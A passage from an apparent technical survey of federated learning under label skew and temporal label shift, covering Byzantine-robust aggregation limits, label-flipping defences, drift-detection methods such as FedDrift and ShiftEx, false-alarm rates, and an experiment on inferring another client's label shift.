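If two of ten clients are malicious, the right side is G²/12 when B² is 0 and G²/4 when B² is 2. At B² = 3 the denominator reaches zero, and no algorithm can guarantee anything. The share of malicious clients must be below 1 / (2 + B²), whereas earlier theory put the threshold at one half.

This agrees better with experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and added between one and nine attackers. All four robust rules they tried, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, a threshold that corresponds to B² = 2.

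Two later papers support the result with different arguments. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a lower bound using a similar pair of problems, for which a robust rule returns the same average although the right solutions differ. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) shows that the best known guarantee for training with a robust rule can't be improved without knowing more about the rule than its κ, which limits how far the rule's output may be from the honest average. The guarantee is an error of order κG² / (1 − κB²), and the proof constructs a rule whose small permitted errors in every round add up until training settles on the wrong solution.

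### When the plain average is safer

The limits above assume that attackers can send any update. A client with false labels is less dangerous if it otherwise trains as instructed, because its update can't be arbitrarily large. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that Byzantine failures, in which clients can send arbitrary updates, harm a model's ability to handle new data more than poisoned data does.

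Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied this weaker threat. Let A be the largest distance between a tampered client's gradient and the honest average, and ξ the largest such distance for an honest client. Plain averaging then has a squared error of order δ²A². Any algorithm that doesn't know which clients are honest has a worst-case error of at least the order of

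δ² · min(A², ξ²)

When honest clients differ from the average about as much as tampered ones do, A and ξ are of similar size, and no such algorithm can beat the plain average by more than a constant factor. Peng and colleagues showed that A and ξ are similar for a simple classifier when each client has one class, and they measured the same in neural networks. The guarantee for the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each weight, gets worse without limit as the tampered share approaches one half.

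They tested this with ten clients, one of which had false labels. When MNIST was split evenly among the clients and the classifier was simple, plain averaging was clearly the least accurate method. With a moderate Dirichlet partition of CIFAR-10, it was among the most accurate. With one class per client, it was the most accurate method on both datasets, although every method was less accurate than training without false labels.

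Some of that shortfall was unavoidable. The tampered client held the only examples of its class, so even a server that identified and excluded it would have lost the class.

### Defences against label flipping

A defence needs more information to separate the eight-and-two cases. Clients can provide some by reporting how accurate the global model is on their own data. False labels lower this figure because the model's correct predictions count as mistakes.

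Honest clients with difficult classes also report low accuracy. Suppose the model recognises 90% of colds but only 50% of flu cases. A clinic with 80% colds and 20% flu will report about 82%, and one with the reverse about 58%. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that uses such reports without adjustment. When CIFAR-10 was divided among 20 honest clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the defence excluded 18.3 of them on average, and the global model's accuracy fell to 16.3%.

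Their own method, AntiFLipper, asks each client for its number of examples and of correct predictions in every class. The server pools these to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, and then calculates

residual = reported accuracy − Σ_c (client's share of class c × pooled accuracy on class c)

Both honest clinics in the example have a residual of about zero, while a client with false labels tends to have a negative residual. The server also compares the direction of each client's last-layer update with the median direction. It keeps a trust score for each client across rounds, excludes a client only after repeated warnings, and never excludes more than 40% of the clients.

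Rahman and colleagues compared this with four other detection methods. Multi-Krum keeps several mutually close updates, FLAME groups similar models, and LFighter groups clients by their last-layer gradients. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from clean examples. In the tests below, 8 of the 20 clients had flipped all their labels.

| Method | Extra information | Moderate skew (α = 1): attackers found | Honest clients excluded | Strong skew (α = 0.1): attackers found | Honest clients excluded |
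|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Number of attackers | 75% | 33% | – | – |
| FLAME | None | 42% | 17% | – | – |
| LFighter | None | 46% | 8% | 21% | 28% |
| FLTrust | 100 clean examples at the server | 92% | 44% | 58% | 53% |
| AntiFLipper | Class counts and history | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| AntiFLipper, attackers falsify reports | Class counts and history | 100% | 0% | 4% | 6% |

Under strong skew, LFighter excluded a larger share of honest clients than of attackers. FLTrust shows that clean data at the server is not enough by itself to tell the two apart, since an honest client with unusual labels can also send an update that conflicts with a balanced set of examples.

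AntiFLipper's results are much better, but they come from three runs per setting and depend on clients reporting truthfully. When attackers falsified their reports under moderate skew, the check on update directions still caught them all. Under strong skew, honest updates vary so much in direction that this check fails, and the method found only 1 of 24 attackers over three runs.

The correction for label mix does not help when only one client holds a class. The pooled accuracy on that class is then the client's own accuracy, so the class adds nothing to the client's residual. If the client holds no other class, its residual is exactly zero, whether its labels are true or false. Rahman and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem, in which attackers who held most of a class lowered the accuracy that the server expected of them.

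The protection can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Under strong skew, AntiFLipper excluded no honest client but reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for ordinary FedAvg, probably because of its unequal trust scores. Clients also have to disclose their exact label counts, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that secure aggregation could limit the disclosure to pooled totals.

Other recent proposals test the clients' models on data held at the server. In Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, the server measures each model's loss on trusted data, clusters the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages only the low-loss group. The method does not require an estimate of the number of attackers, and it can work with only one honest client besides the server.

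The method assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Under label skew, an honest client with only one class would train a model that does badly on a balanced test, so the method would put it in the high-loss group. The grouping also starts from the lowest and highest losses, so unless all losses are equal, it leaves out at least one client in every round, even if every client is honest.

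*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much false labels lower the accuracy of a client's own model. Three clients learned to recognise attacks in network traffic, each with a different mix of attack types. When one client had 60% of its labels flipped, its model's accuracy on a shared test set fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but with 20% flipped it was still 99.82%. This is weak evidence that a client's accuracy can reveal false labels, because it comes from a single run with decision trees. The study also did not test a detector or measure how far accuracy on the same test set would fall for honest clients with strongly skewed labels.

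### Removing clients whose weights diverge

Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, propose a check that needs neither reports nor data at the server. After local training, the server compares the weights of every pair of clients:

d = ‖w₁ − w₂‖ / [½ (‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖)]

The distance between two models is 0 if they are identical and at most 2. The server can remove a client from training if its distances exceed some threshold. This is called "client drift" detection, but "drift" here means that a client's data differ significantly from everyone else's.

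The check measures how much models differ, and honest label skew also makes them differ. In the model whose only weight is a bias, clinic A's optimum is −2.20 and clinic B's is 0.41. If a third clinic has 10% flu, like A, but someone has swapped its labels, it appears to have 90% flu and its optimum is 2.20. The optima of honest clinic B and the tampered clinic both have the opposite sign from A's, so the check gives both the same distance from A, which is 2.

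Real networks have many more weights and start each round from a common model, so their distances would be much smaller. The difficulty remains because Zhao and colleagues found that skewed labels push the weights in every layer away from those that pooled training produces.

Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García tried the check on 50,000 synthetic cancer records, divided by country among ten clients of nearly equal size, and it flagged none of the clients. They give no value for the threshold and included no client with false labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how many attackers the check would find. They leave testing on clients with non-IID data, where wrongful removals are most likely, to future work.

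Their proposal also treats honest changes as a reason for removal, because it counts labelling errors, different imaging equipment and changes in a client's data as unintentional poisoning. Tsai and colleagues found that honest clients that lack some classes can still improve the global model, so removing them can make the model worse. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García mention grouping similar clients as an alternative. This would keep an unusual clinic in training, but a clinic that is the only holder of a class could end up in a group by itself, and the other clinics would still not learn from its patients.

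## Why clients often cannot tell a shift from ordinary heterogeneity: the problem posed since 2022

A clinic's data can look unusual even when nobody is attacking and every label is correct. Its patients may always have differed from those at other clinics, or something may have changed recently.

For years, researchers studied these two situations separately. Most work on label skew assumed that each client's data stay the same, and most work on changing data assumed a single dataset in one place. Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues studied them together in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2023), which first appeared in 2022 and was, to their knowledge, the first explicit study of data that differ both across clients and over time. They use "concept drift" for any change in a client's P(x, y) from one time step to the next, so the term includes temporal label shift.

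The real-world example uses satellite images from 16 years, which a model has to classify by type of building and land use. Each of five world regions acts as a client. In Africa, the share of places of worship fell and the share of single-family homes rose, but the worldwide label mix changed slowly, so a server monitoring only that mix would have detected little. After the largest change, in 2014, a model trained on all regions was 48% accurate on African images and 66% accurate elsewhere.

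However, the 18-point gap is between Africa and other regions, not between Africa before and after the shift. If African images were always harder for the model, part of the gap existed before the shift.

### A shift from what?

Two formal definitions from 2026 show how much depends on the reference distribution. Ojewale, Chis and colleagues (2026), in *FlashbackCL*, split a client's deviation into two parts. They apply the split to a model's expected error, but it works the same way for the share of patients with flu:

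clinic now − long-run average of all clinics = (clinic now − all clinics now) + (all clinics now − long-run average of all clinics)

They call the first bracket spatial heterogeneity and the second temporal drift. Suppose a clinic has 60% flu in January, when the average over all clinics is 35% and the long-run average is 20%. The total deviation is 40 points, made up of 25 points of spatial heterogeneity (60 − 35) and 15 points of temporal drift (35 − 20). A clinic that has had 60% flu for ten years gets the same two numbers as one that had 10% in December, because the formula does not include the clinic's own past.

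Röder and Schleif (2026), in *STORMGUIDE-FL*, use each client's past. They measure heterogeneity between clients as the largest distance between two clients' time-averaged distributions, and change within clients as the largest distance between one client's distributions at two different times. They define these measures for inputs, but the same definitions can be applied to labels.

In an example with two clinics of equal size, flu makes up 10% of clinic A's cases in the first half of the year and 60% in the second, while clinic B has the reverse. Each clinic averages 35% over the year, and the two combined average 35% in each half.

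| Definition | Difference between clients | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | 25 points at each clinic | 0 |
| Röder and Schleif | 0 | 50 points |

Both calculations are correct. They give opposite answers because one compares each clinic with the federation's average and the other compares it with itself.

When a client moves, differences between places can also become changes over time in its data. *C2FL* (2026) simulates devices that travel between four areas with different data. A device's data change whenever it enters a new area, even though nothing has changed in any of the areas. Similarly, a mobile clinic that drives from clinic A's town to clinic B's would record a jump in flu even if nobody new had caught it.

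### What a client knows about each reference

A client has different information about each of the three possible references.

| Reference | What the client knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Its own past | The labels it has kept | How much its label mix normally varies |
| Other clients | The global model, which reflects their combined data | Each client's label mix and how widely the mixes vary |
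| Place of use | Its own recent labels, if the model will serve the same patients | The label mix anywhere else |

A client knows its own past best, but it still has to choose which part to compare with the present. If flu rises to 60% of its labels every January, this January's labels differ greatly from October's but not from last January's. The client may also have deleted its old records. Ojewale and colleagues do not assume that clients can access data from earlier rounds.

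To compare itself with others, a client needs to know how clients vary. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes federated data as the result of two random draws, first a client from the population of clients and then an example from that client's data. A clinic may have thousands of examples from the second draw, but its only sample from the first is itself. According to the survey, how clients differ in real federated data is an important open question.

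Clients often know least about the label mix where the model will be used. A clinic that will use the model on its own patients can use its recent labels as a guide to that mix. But if the model will be used at a village practice that took no part in training, no client has seen that practice's label mix.

### When a rise in flu is unusual

Suppose the share of a clinic's patients with flu rises from 30% in one month to 40% in the next. If the true prevalence has not changed, and each month has n records, the usual test statistic is

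z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.35 × 0.65 × 2/n)

where 0.35 is the share in both months together. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a significant change, because chance alone produces one only 5% of the time. With 100 records a month, z is 1.5, so the clinic can't rule out chance. With 400, z is 3.0, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

This test compares the rise with a prevalence that never moves. Real prevalence moves all the time, with weather, school holidays and whatever is going around. Suppose the change in true prevalence from one month to the next is random, with a standard deviation of 8 points. This adds 0.08² to the variance under the square root:

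| Records per month | z if prevalence is normally constant | z if it normally moves by 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 14.8 | 1.2 |

With more records, the clinic can be certain that the rise is real, but a rise of this size is still not unusual. However many patients the clinic sees, z cannot exceed 0.10/0.08 = 1.25, and a change of at least 10 points in either direction happens in about one month out of five.

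The clinic would have to estimate the 8-point figure from its own history, which takes many months of data, not just many patients. If it has seen only four monthly changes, with a typical size of 8 points, a 95% confidence interval for the true typical size runs from about 5 to 23 points. A rise of 10 points would barely count as unusual if the true size were 5 points, and would be smaller than most monthly changes if it were 23.

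### When a clinic is unusual among clinics

Now suppose a clinic has 60% flu and asks whether this is normal for the federation. The answer depends on how widely prevalence varies between clinics. The beta distribution, which is the Dirichlet distribution for two classes, can describe both a federation in which clinics differ enormously and one in which they are nearly alike:

| | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(50, 50) |
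|---|---|---|
| Average prevalence | 50% | 50% |
| Range of the middle 90% of clinics | 1% to 99% | 42% to 58% |
| Clinics with 60% flu or more | 44% | 2% |

A clinic with 60% prevalence is ordinary in the wide federation but an outlier in the narrow one. Telling every clinic the average prevalence would not help, because the average is 50% in both.

The clinic's own prevalence, close to 60%, is about 1.7 times as common in the narrow federation as in the wide one, where many clinics are near 0% or 100%. This slightly favours the narrow federation, where the clinic is an outlier, but the evidence is far too weak to settle the question. The clinic would need to know how other clinics' prevalences are spread, and those clinics may not want to disclose them.

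In a simulation, the researcher sets this spread. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) recommends that researchers report both how they divided the data and an explicit measure of heterogeneity, but a real federation has no such description.

Label rates can vary very widely between clients. *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026), a study of federated learning in online education, uses a dataset in which 130 people reported whether their minds were wandering. The overall rate was 30%, but 8 people reported mind wandering in every sample and 15 never did. Small samples explain part of this, but only 15 of the 130 people had four samples or fewer, so at least 8 of the 23 extreme cases had five or more. A client's rate of 0% or 100% is therefore not necessarily a sign that anything has changed.

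### Why accuracy is a poor alarm

A client could monitor the model's performance instead of the labels. Jothimurugesan and colleagues use a test of this kind, which signals a change when the model's loss on new data rises by more than a set amount. They explicitly assume that changes that matter make the model's predictions worse and that each client has enough data to measure this.

A label shift does not always make predictions less accurate. In the earlier fever example, a model that diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever is right for 80% of patients with flu and 80% of patients without it. Its accuracy therefore stays at 80% when the share of patients with flu rises from 10% to 60%, or to any other level.

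Validation data, which a client sets aside to test its model, can also hide a shift. Suppose a clinic goes from 90% colds and 10% flu to the reverse, and replaces both its training and validation data. A local model that always answers "cold" is 90% accurate before the change, and a retrained model that always answers "flu" is 90% accurate after it, so the clinic sees no change in accuracy. An old validation set would reveal the shift, but it would measure performance on a mix of patients that the clinic no longer has.

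A client's accuracy can also fall when its data have not changed, because the server sends a new global model every round. Suppose the model recognises 90% of colds and 50% of flu cases in one round. In the next round, few of the participating clinics have flu patients, and the figures become 92% and 30%. Accuracy then drops from 58% to 42% at a clinic with 20% colds and 80% flu, but only from 82% to 80% at a clinic with the opposite mix.

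Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, in *Explainable Federated Learning*, name heterogeneity as one reason why normal variation is hard to distinguish from a true shift. Their detector records how much the clients' losses vary over a number of rounds, then raises an alarm only when the variation exceeds what it recorded. It also begins to count towards an alarm only in a round where the federation's overall loss has risen, so that it doesn't treat the model's improvement as a change in the data. But if many clinics shift towards a disease that the model classifies well, the overall loss falls and the detector raises no alarm.

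Averaging over clients can also hide a shift. Jagtani and colleagues simulated a change that made one input more important at some clients, but its importance fell at others, so the average barely moved. They therefore compare the whole set of clients' values with the sets from recent rounds, without tracking which value belongs to which client. This reveals growing disagreement between clients, but it would miss two equally large clinics exchanging label mixes, because their losses under an unchanged model would swap.

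A client also has to identify the kind of change. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* says that real federated datasets are likely to mix several kinds of difference. If a factory starts making a new product, counting labels would show a change in how common defects are but not in how they look. Without labels, a change in the inputs can look just like a new label mix.

### False alarms across a thousand clients

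A test that is reliable for one client can produce mostly false alarms across a large federation. If 1,000 clients each run a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 will report a shift in a month when nothing has changed. If ten clients do change and the test detects eight of them, the federation receives about 58 alarms, and roughly six in seven are false.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A client that runs an independent 5% test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) points out that overlapping time windows, in which the same records enter several tests, complicate the problem further, and that false alarms can be expensive if each one leads to retraining or a manual inspection of the data.

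Methods for detecting changes in a single stream of data often guarantee a minimum average time until the first false alarm. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains that giving every stream this guarantee does not limit the share of all alarms that are false. If each of 1,000 clients has one false alarm per 100 months on average, the federation gets about ten false alarms a month.

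The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. For 1,000 clients, this raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 4.06. The rise from 30% to 40% flu was significant with 400 records a month, but at the higher threshold a clinic would need about 750 a month for an even chance of detecting it, which is more than many phones and small practices will ever have.

A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false detections among all detections. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that this can cause long delays when a change comes late, because the threshold may be much higher by then.

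A client cannot make these corrections alone because it doesn't know how many others are running tests. The corrections also don't account for normal variation. If flu's share usually moves by 8 points a month and a test treats it as constant, more data will produce more alarms, all caused by real but ordinary changes.

### An experiment with competing manufacturers

Brunner and Montuoro (2024), in *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue*, tested whether one client can detect a label shift at another. They were concerned with manufacturers that train a shared model to predict defective parts. A company that starts making a new component may produce more defects at first, and a competitor that noticed the shift could learn when the new product was coming.

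The curious client follows the protocol and sees only the global model. It compares the models from successive rounds in three ways:

- It compares the weights directly.
- It passes a fixed set of its own data through each model and compares the outputs of the layers, which Brunner and Montuoro call internal representations.
- It subtracts one round's weights from the next to approximate the gradients and compares these between rounds.

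Before comparing, the client removes its own contribution from the average. This requires only the number of clients that took part. The client detects a shift at least one round after it occurs.

Brunner and Montuoro began with a single network trained on 6,700 MNIST digits, without federation. After ten passes over the data, they changed the ratio of even to odd digits from about 50–50 to 80–20. The shift was not visible in the validation loss, but it was visible in every comparison of the network's internal state. Weights were less sensitive than representations and gradients, and later layers generally revealed more than earlier ones.

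They then used FedAvg on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on Census (personal records with two income classes). In every case, the clients started with IID data. To compare signals, they extended each signal's recent trend in a straight line to the round of the shift and measured how far the actual value was from it. With two clients, one of which shifted by varying amounts, they found the following:

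| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rounds | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Round of the shift | 11 | 21 | 51 |
| Signal they highlight | Gradients | Gradients | Representations |
| Response of that signal | Reacted even to subtle shifts | Reacted even to subtle shifts | Grew in proportion to the shift |
| Response of validation loss | Clear only for severe shifts | Clear only for severe shifts | Some response to subtle shifts |

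On the two image datasets, subtle shifts sometimes produced larger reactions than severe ones, so the size of the reaction was a poor measure of the size of the shift.

The difference between images and census records may come from how much the classes overlap. A digit is nearly always recognisable, so the best prediction hardly depends on how common each digit is. People with similar jobs and education can fall into either income class, so the label mix matters more for prediction. If this explanation is right, the validation loss failed to reveal the image shifts partly because they did little harm. Missing such shifts matters less to an operator who wants an accurate model than to a company that wants to keep a secret.

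In a second test, Brunner and Montuoro increased the number of clients from two to three, five and ten. The ratio of even to odd classes moved to 70–30 on the image datasets and to 60–40 on Census, the latter relative to an original mix that was already uneven. The shift was still visible in every case, but they expect the method to fail with thousands of clients because each client would have too little influence on the average.

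The five-client test diluted the shift most, so the ten-client test was less demanding than it seems. Three clients shifted in the ten-client test, compared with one in each of the smaller federations. Once the curious client has removed its own contribution, the shifting clients make up a third of the remaining clients in the federation of ten, but only a quarter in the federation of five.

The experiments show that a shift can leave a trace in the model that does not show up in validation loss, but not that a client could recognise the trace without already knowing when to look. Brunner and Montuoro measured the jump at the round when they knew the shift had happened, and did not report how often other rounds would have caused a false alarm. They also describe no run in which new data arrived with the old label ratio, so some of the jump might come from the new examples rather than the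 new label mix. The most useful signal differed between datasets, and a client would have to choose a signal in advance.

Most importantly, Brunner and Montuoro's clients all began with the same distribution and took part in every round, so the global model changed smoothly until the shift. In a federation where each client has one class and the server picks a random tenth of the clients each round, the label mix behind the global model changes every round, and the model may jump each time. Brunner and Montuoro did not test whether a real shift would stand out against these jumps, which is the hard case.

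### What each wrong verdict costs

A client that mistakes ordinary variation for a shift may throw away good data or train separately from clients that could have helped it. Jothimurugesan and colleagues propose giving each distinct distribution its own model. They explain that such a system can err by creating several models for one distribution, so that each learns from only part of the relevant data, or by using one model for several distributions, so that it learns from contradictory data.

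In *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the first error in FedDrift, Jothimurugesan and colleagues' method. They changed which labels were correct for some clients during training. When all clients had similar label mixes, FedDrift correctly merged the models of clients that followed the same labelling rule. When a Dirichlet partition with parameter 0.1 gave clients different label mixes, FedDrift kept those models separate, because differences in label mix also increase the loss it uses to compare models.

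The separation probably reduced accuracy. With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, FedDrift reached 38.1% accuracy after the change, while FedAvg, which ignores changes, reached 54.9%. Without any change, the two had performed equally well. But with 100 clients on Fashion-MNIST, FedDrift did better than FedAvg, reaching 80.5% compared with 68.0%.

Recognising a change but mistaking its kind also does harm. Peng and Tang (2025), in *FedDAA*, argue that a client should discard old data after a change in P(y | x), because the old labels are now wrong, but keep them after a change in label proportions. Methods that treat every change as a change in P(y | x) lose useful knowledge.

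This advice is sound, but Peng and Tang justify it by assuming that label shift leaves P(y | x) unchanged, which is false in the fever example. After flu rises from 10% to 60%, a feverish patient's correct probability of flu is 0.86, but a model trained on equal amounts of old and new records would estimate 0.68. The clinic should keep the old records because they still show what flu looks like, but it should not use them to estimate how common flu is.

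If nobody notices a shift, the model keeps using outdated label proportions. Ojewale and colleagues studied this in Flashback, a method that counts how often each label has appeared in training and uses the counts to decide how strongly to protect the model's knowledge of each class. The counts never fall, so the method continues to protect a class that has disappeared from every client's data.

Their remedy multiplies the old counts by a factor λ in every round, so a count loses half its weight in about 14 rounds at λ = 0.95 and in 69 at λ = 0.99. Lowering λ makes the counts adapt faster, but also makes them more sensitive to the random choice of clients in each round, so the tradeoff is again between false alarms and missed shifts. On CIFAR-10, their full method reached 55.7% to 57.5% accuracy under changing label mixes, compared with about 52% for Flashback. Most of the gain came from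 another component, in which clients store and reuse old examples, so the result is weak evidence about how much harm the outdated counts did.

*Shift Happens* (2025) warns that updates from clients whose data have changed can make the global model worse even for clients whose data have not. *FedTeddi* (2025), by contrast, treats a change in a client's label proportions as a sign that its new data are worth learning from, and considers this when choosing clients for the next round.

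### Can clients ignore the distinction?

Some researchers think a federation doesn't need to know whether a difference is old or new, as long as every client gets a suitable model. In *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) treat differences between two clients' data in the same round and differences between one client's data in two rounds as cases of the same problem. In their method, Feroma, each client summarises its current data in a short profile, with random noise added for privacy. The server compares this profile with every client's profile from the previous round, then gives the client a weighted average of the models of the clients with the most similar profiles.

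A clinic where flu has just risen from 10% to 60% would therefore receive models from clinics that had about 60% last time, and nobody has to decide whether a shift has occurred. Small errors in a profile also change the weights only a little, while a wrong yes-or-no decision can make a client discard all its old data.

Li and colleagues tested the method on changes in inputs, label proportions and labelling rules, and averaged the results over all of them:

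| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Office-Home (everyday objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 71.8% | 33.0% | 59.1% | 41.0% |
| FedDrift | 57.0% | 29.2% | 72.3% | 42.1% |
| Feroma | 90.7% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 42.4% |

Feroma was far ahead on the datasets with artificial changes and about level with FedDrift on the two real-world ones. The artificial changes came every one, two or four rounds, which makes a client's own history much less useful than usual. A clinic whose label mix changes with the seasons has more to gain from using its history.

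*Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) supports the same view with a single model that uses a summary of each client's data. When several kinds of heterogeneity occurred together, the model was 1% to 6% more accurate than a method given each client's true group. Continuous summaries preserve differences within a group that a group number leaves out.

For pure label shift, the argument is correct in principle. A clinic where 60% of cases are flu needs the same model whether that has been true for a week or ten years. But Feroma can only assign models that already exist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly handle distributions that no client had in training, or that had disappeared by the final round. The first clinic to have an outbreak may therefore have no similar clinic to learn from.

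Clients can have a suitable model and still not know what caused the shift. Someone should repair a faulty camera, and the health authorities should know if flu is spreading. A model that adapts smoothly to both could delay the discovery of either problem.

The distinction also matters when a client estimates its current label mix. The clinic recorded 30% flu last month and 40% this month, with 100 records each month. If prevalence is constant, the clinic should combine both months, which gives 35%. If prevalence typically moves by 8 points from one month to the next, last month should get only about a fifth of the weight, and the best estimate is 38%. To choose between these estimates, the clinic needs to know how much its prevalence normally varies.

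## Detecting shifts when clients have labels: methods from 2022 to 2026

A client that has labels can count them and compare its current label mix with any earlier one it has kept. It can also measure how well the current model does on its new data. Some methods use these measurements to detect whether a client's data have changed. Others match clients with similar data without testing for change.

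### FedDrift: a rise in the local loss

FedDrift, the method of Jothimurugesan and colleagues, watches the loss. Training runs in time steps of many rounds each, and new data arrive at the clients with every step. The server can hold several models, one for each group of clients. A time step goes as follows:

1. Each client measures the loss of every model on its new data.
2. If even the lowest loss is more than δ above the lowest loss of the previous step, the client reports a shift and starts a model of its own. Otherwise it joins the group whose model has the lowest loss.
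3. Clients test each group's model on samples of the other groups' data, and the server calculates a distance between every two groups.
4. The server merges the two closest groups and repeats this until no two groups are closer than δ.
5. Each group trains its model with FedAvg.

The distance between groups i and j is

D(i, j) = max(L_ij − L_ii, L_ji − L_jj, 0)

where L_ij is the loss of group i's model on group j's data. Two groups are close if each model does almost as well on the other group's data as on its own.

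FedDrift raises an alarm only when none of the existing models suits the client any more. If flu rises at a clinic and another group's model already suits the new label mix, the clinic changes groups without reporting a shift. This happened with the satellite images described in the previous section. When Africa's label mix changed in 2014, FedDrift gave the region the model it had been training for Oceania.

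Some label shifts don't raise the loss. In the fever example, suppose a model fits a clinic where 60% of patients have flu. If flu rises to 90%, the model's average cross-entropy falls from 0.49 to 0.41, because the model does better on flu patients than on the others. Yet the model gives a patient without a fever a 27% chance of flu, when the correct figure is now 69%.

Jothimurugesan and colleagues tried ten values of δ from 0.02 to 0.20 and reported each dataset's results with the value that gave the highest accuracy. An operator can't choose δ this way in advance, although in a single trial, fixing δ at 0.04 changed the results by at most one point.

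The right δ also depends on how much data a client has. If a model is wrong for 20% of patients and each step brings 500 records, chance alone raises the measured error rate by more than four points in about one comparison in 20. With 50 records per step, this happens in about one comparison in four. The synthetic tests avoided this problem by giving every client 500 records per step.

These tests had ten clients and ten time steps of 100 rounds each. One tested concept shift: clients switched at different times between four ways of labelling handwritten digits, for example with the labels of 1 and 2 swapped. FedDrift reached 93.8% accuracy, FedAvg 83.0%, and a reference method that knew the correct grouping 94.3%. The satellite images tested label shift, and on these FedDrift reached 64.8% and FedAvg 58.6%.

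The paper shows a few detection errors but gives no error rates. In one run on the digits, six clients' data changed in the third step, and one of the six kept its old model. In another run, on a simple two-class task with δ lowered to 0.01, three clients raised false alarms in the third step. The server merged the three unnecessary models back into the original within two steps, so the damage was temporary. Merging is a useful safeguard, but it also means that the final model can be accurate even when the detector raises many false alarms.

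### When the correct grouping lowers accuracy

Another experiment tested FedDrift on pure label shift. Each client had data for only two digits at a time (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 6 and 7) and switched to other pairs in later steps. After each step, the researchers tested a client's model on the data that arrived next.

| Method | Accuracy, leaving out steps with a change | Accuracy, all steps |
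|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% | 81.6% |
| Adaptive-FedAvg | 96.7% | 89.4% |
| FedDrift | 99.6% | 70.7% |
| Correct grouping known | 99.7% | 70.8% |

Adaptive-FedAvg trains a single model and adjusts its learning rate when the clients' updates become more variable. Both Adaptive-FedAvg and plain FedAvg performed far better than FedDrift over all steps.

FedDrift did almost exactly as well as the method given the correct grouping, so better detection could hardly have helped. The problem is the response to a shift, which is to train separate models for different groups of clients. A model trained only by clients with 0s and 1s fails when a client's first 2s arrive, whereas a single model for all clients may already have learned 2s from another client. Similarly, a clinic that shares its model only with other measles-free clinics is badly prepared for its first measles patient.

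In their main results for synthetic data, Jothimurugesan and colleagues leave out the time steps at which the data changes, because no client has had a chance to adapt yet. This makes little difference to the ranking of methods on most of their datasets, but it reverses the ranking for label shift. A clinic would still need its model to work during those steps, such as in the first week of an outbreak.

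### ShiftEx: two histograms and a threshold

ShiftEx, the method in *Shift Happens*, compares the data directly. Each client divides its data into time windows and calculates two scores at the end of each window:

- The first score compares the client's label histogram, its share of each class, with the histogram of the previous window.
- The second compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model's next-to-last layer produces for each input. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is large when embeddings from the same window resemble one another more than they resemble embeddings from the other window.

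The client sends the server both scores, the histogram, and a summary of the embeddings. The server flags a label shift if the first score exceeds a threshold, and a covariate shift if the second score exceeds a separate threshold.

The two scores don't separate the two kinds of shift. Because a change in label proportions also changes the inputs, a large enough label shift will trigger both alarms. An alarm from the embeddings alone would suggest that the inputs had changed for another reason.

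To compare histograms, ShiftEx uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two label mixes P = (p₁, p₂, …) and Q = (q₁, q₂, …), with the average mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 for each class, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 nats for identical mixes to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, for mixes with no class in common.

Suppose a clinic goes from 70% colds, 20% flu and 10% measles to 50%, 30% and 20%. The averages are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, which gives

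- first sum: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) = 0.0227
- second sum: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.15) = 0.0211

Half of each makes 0.0219, or about 0.022 nats.

### Why one threshold cannot serve every client

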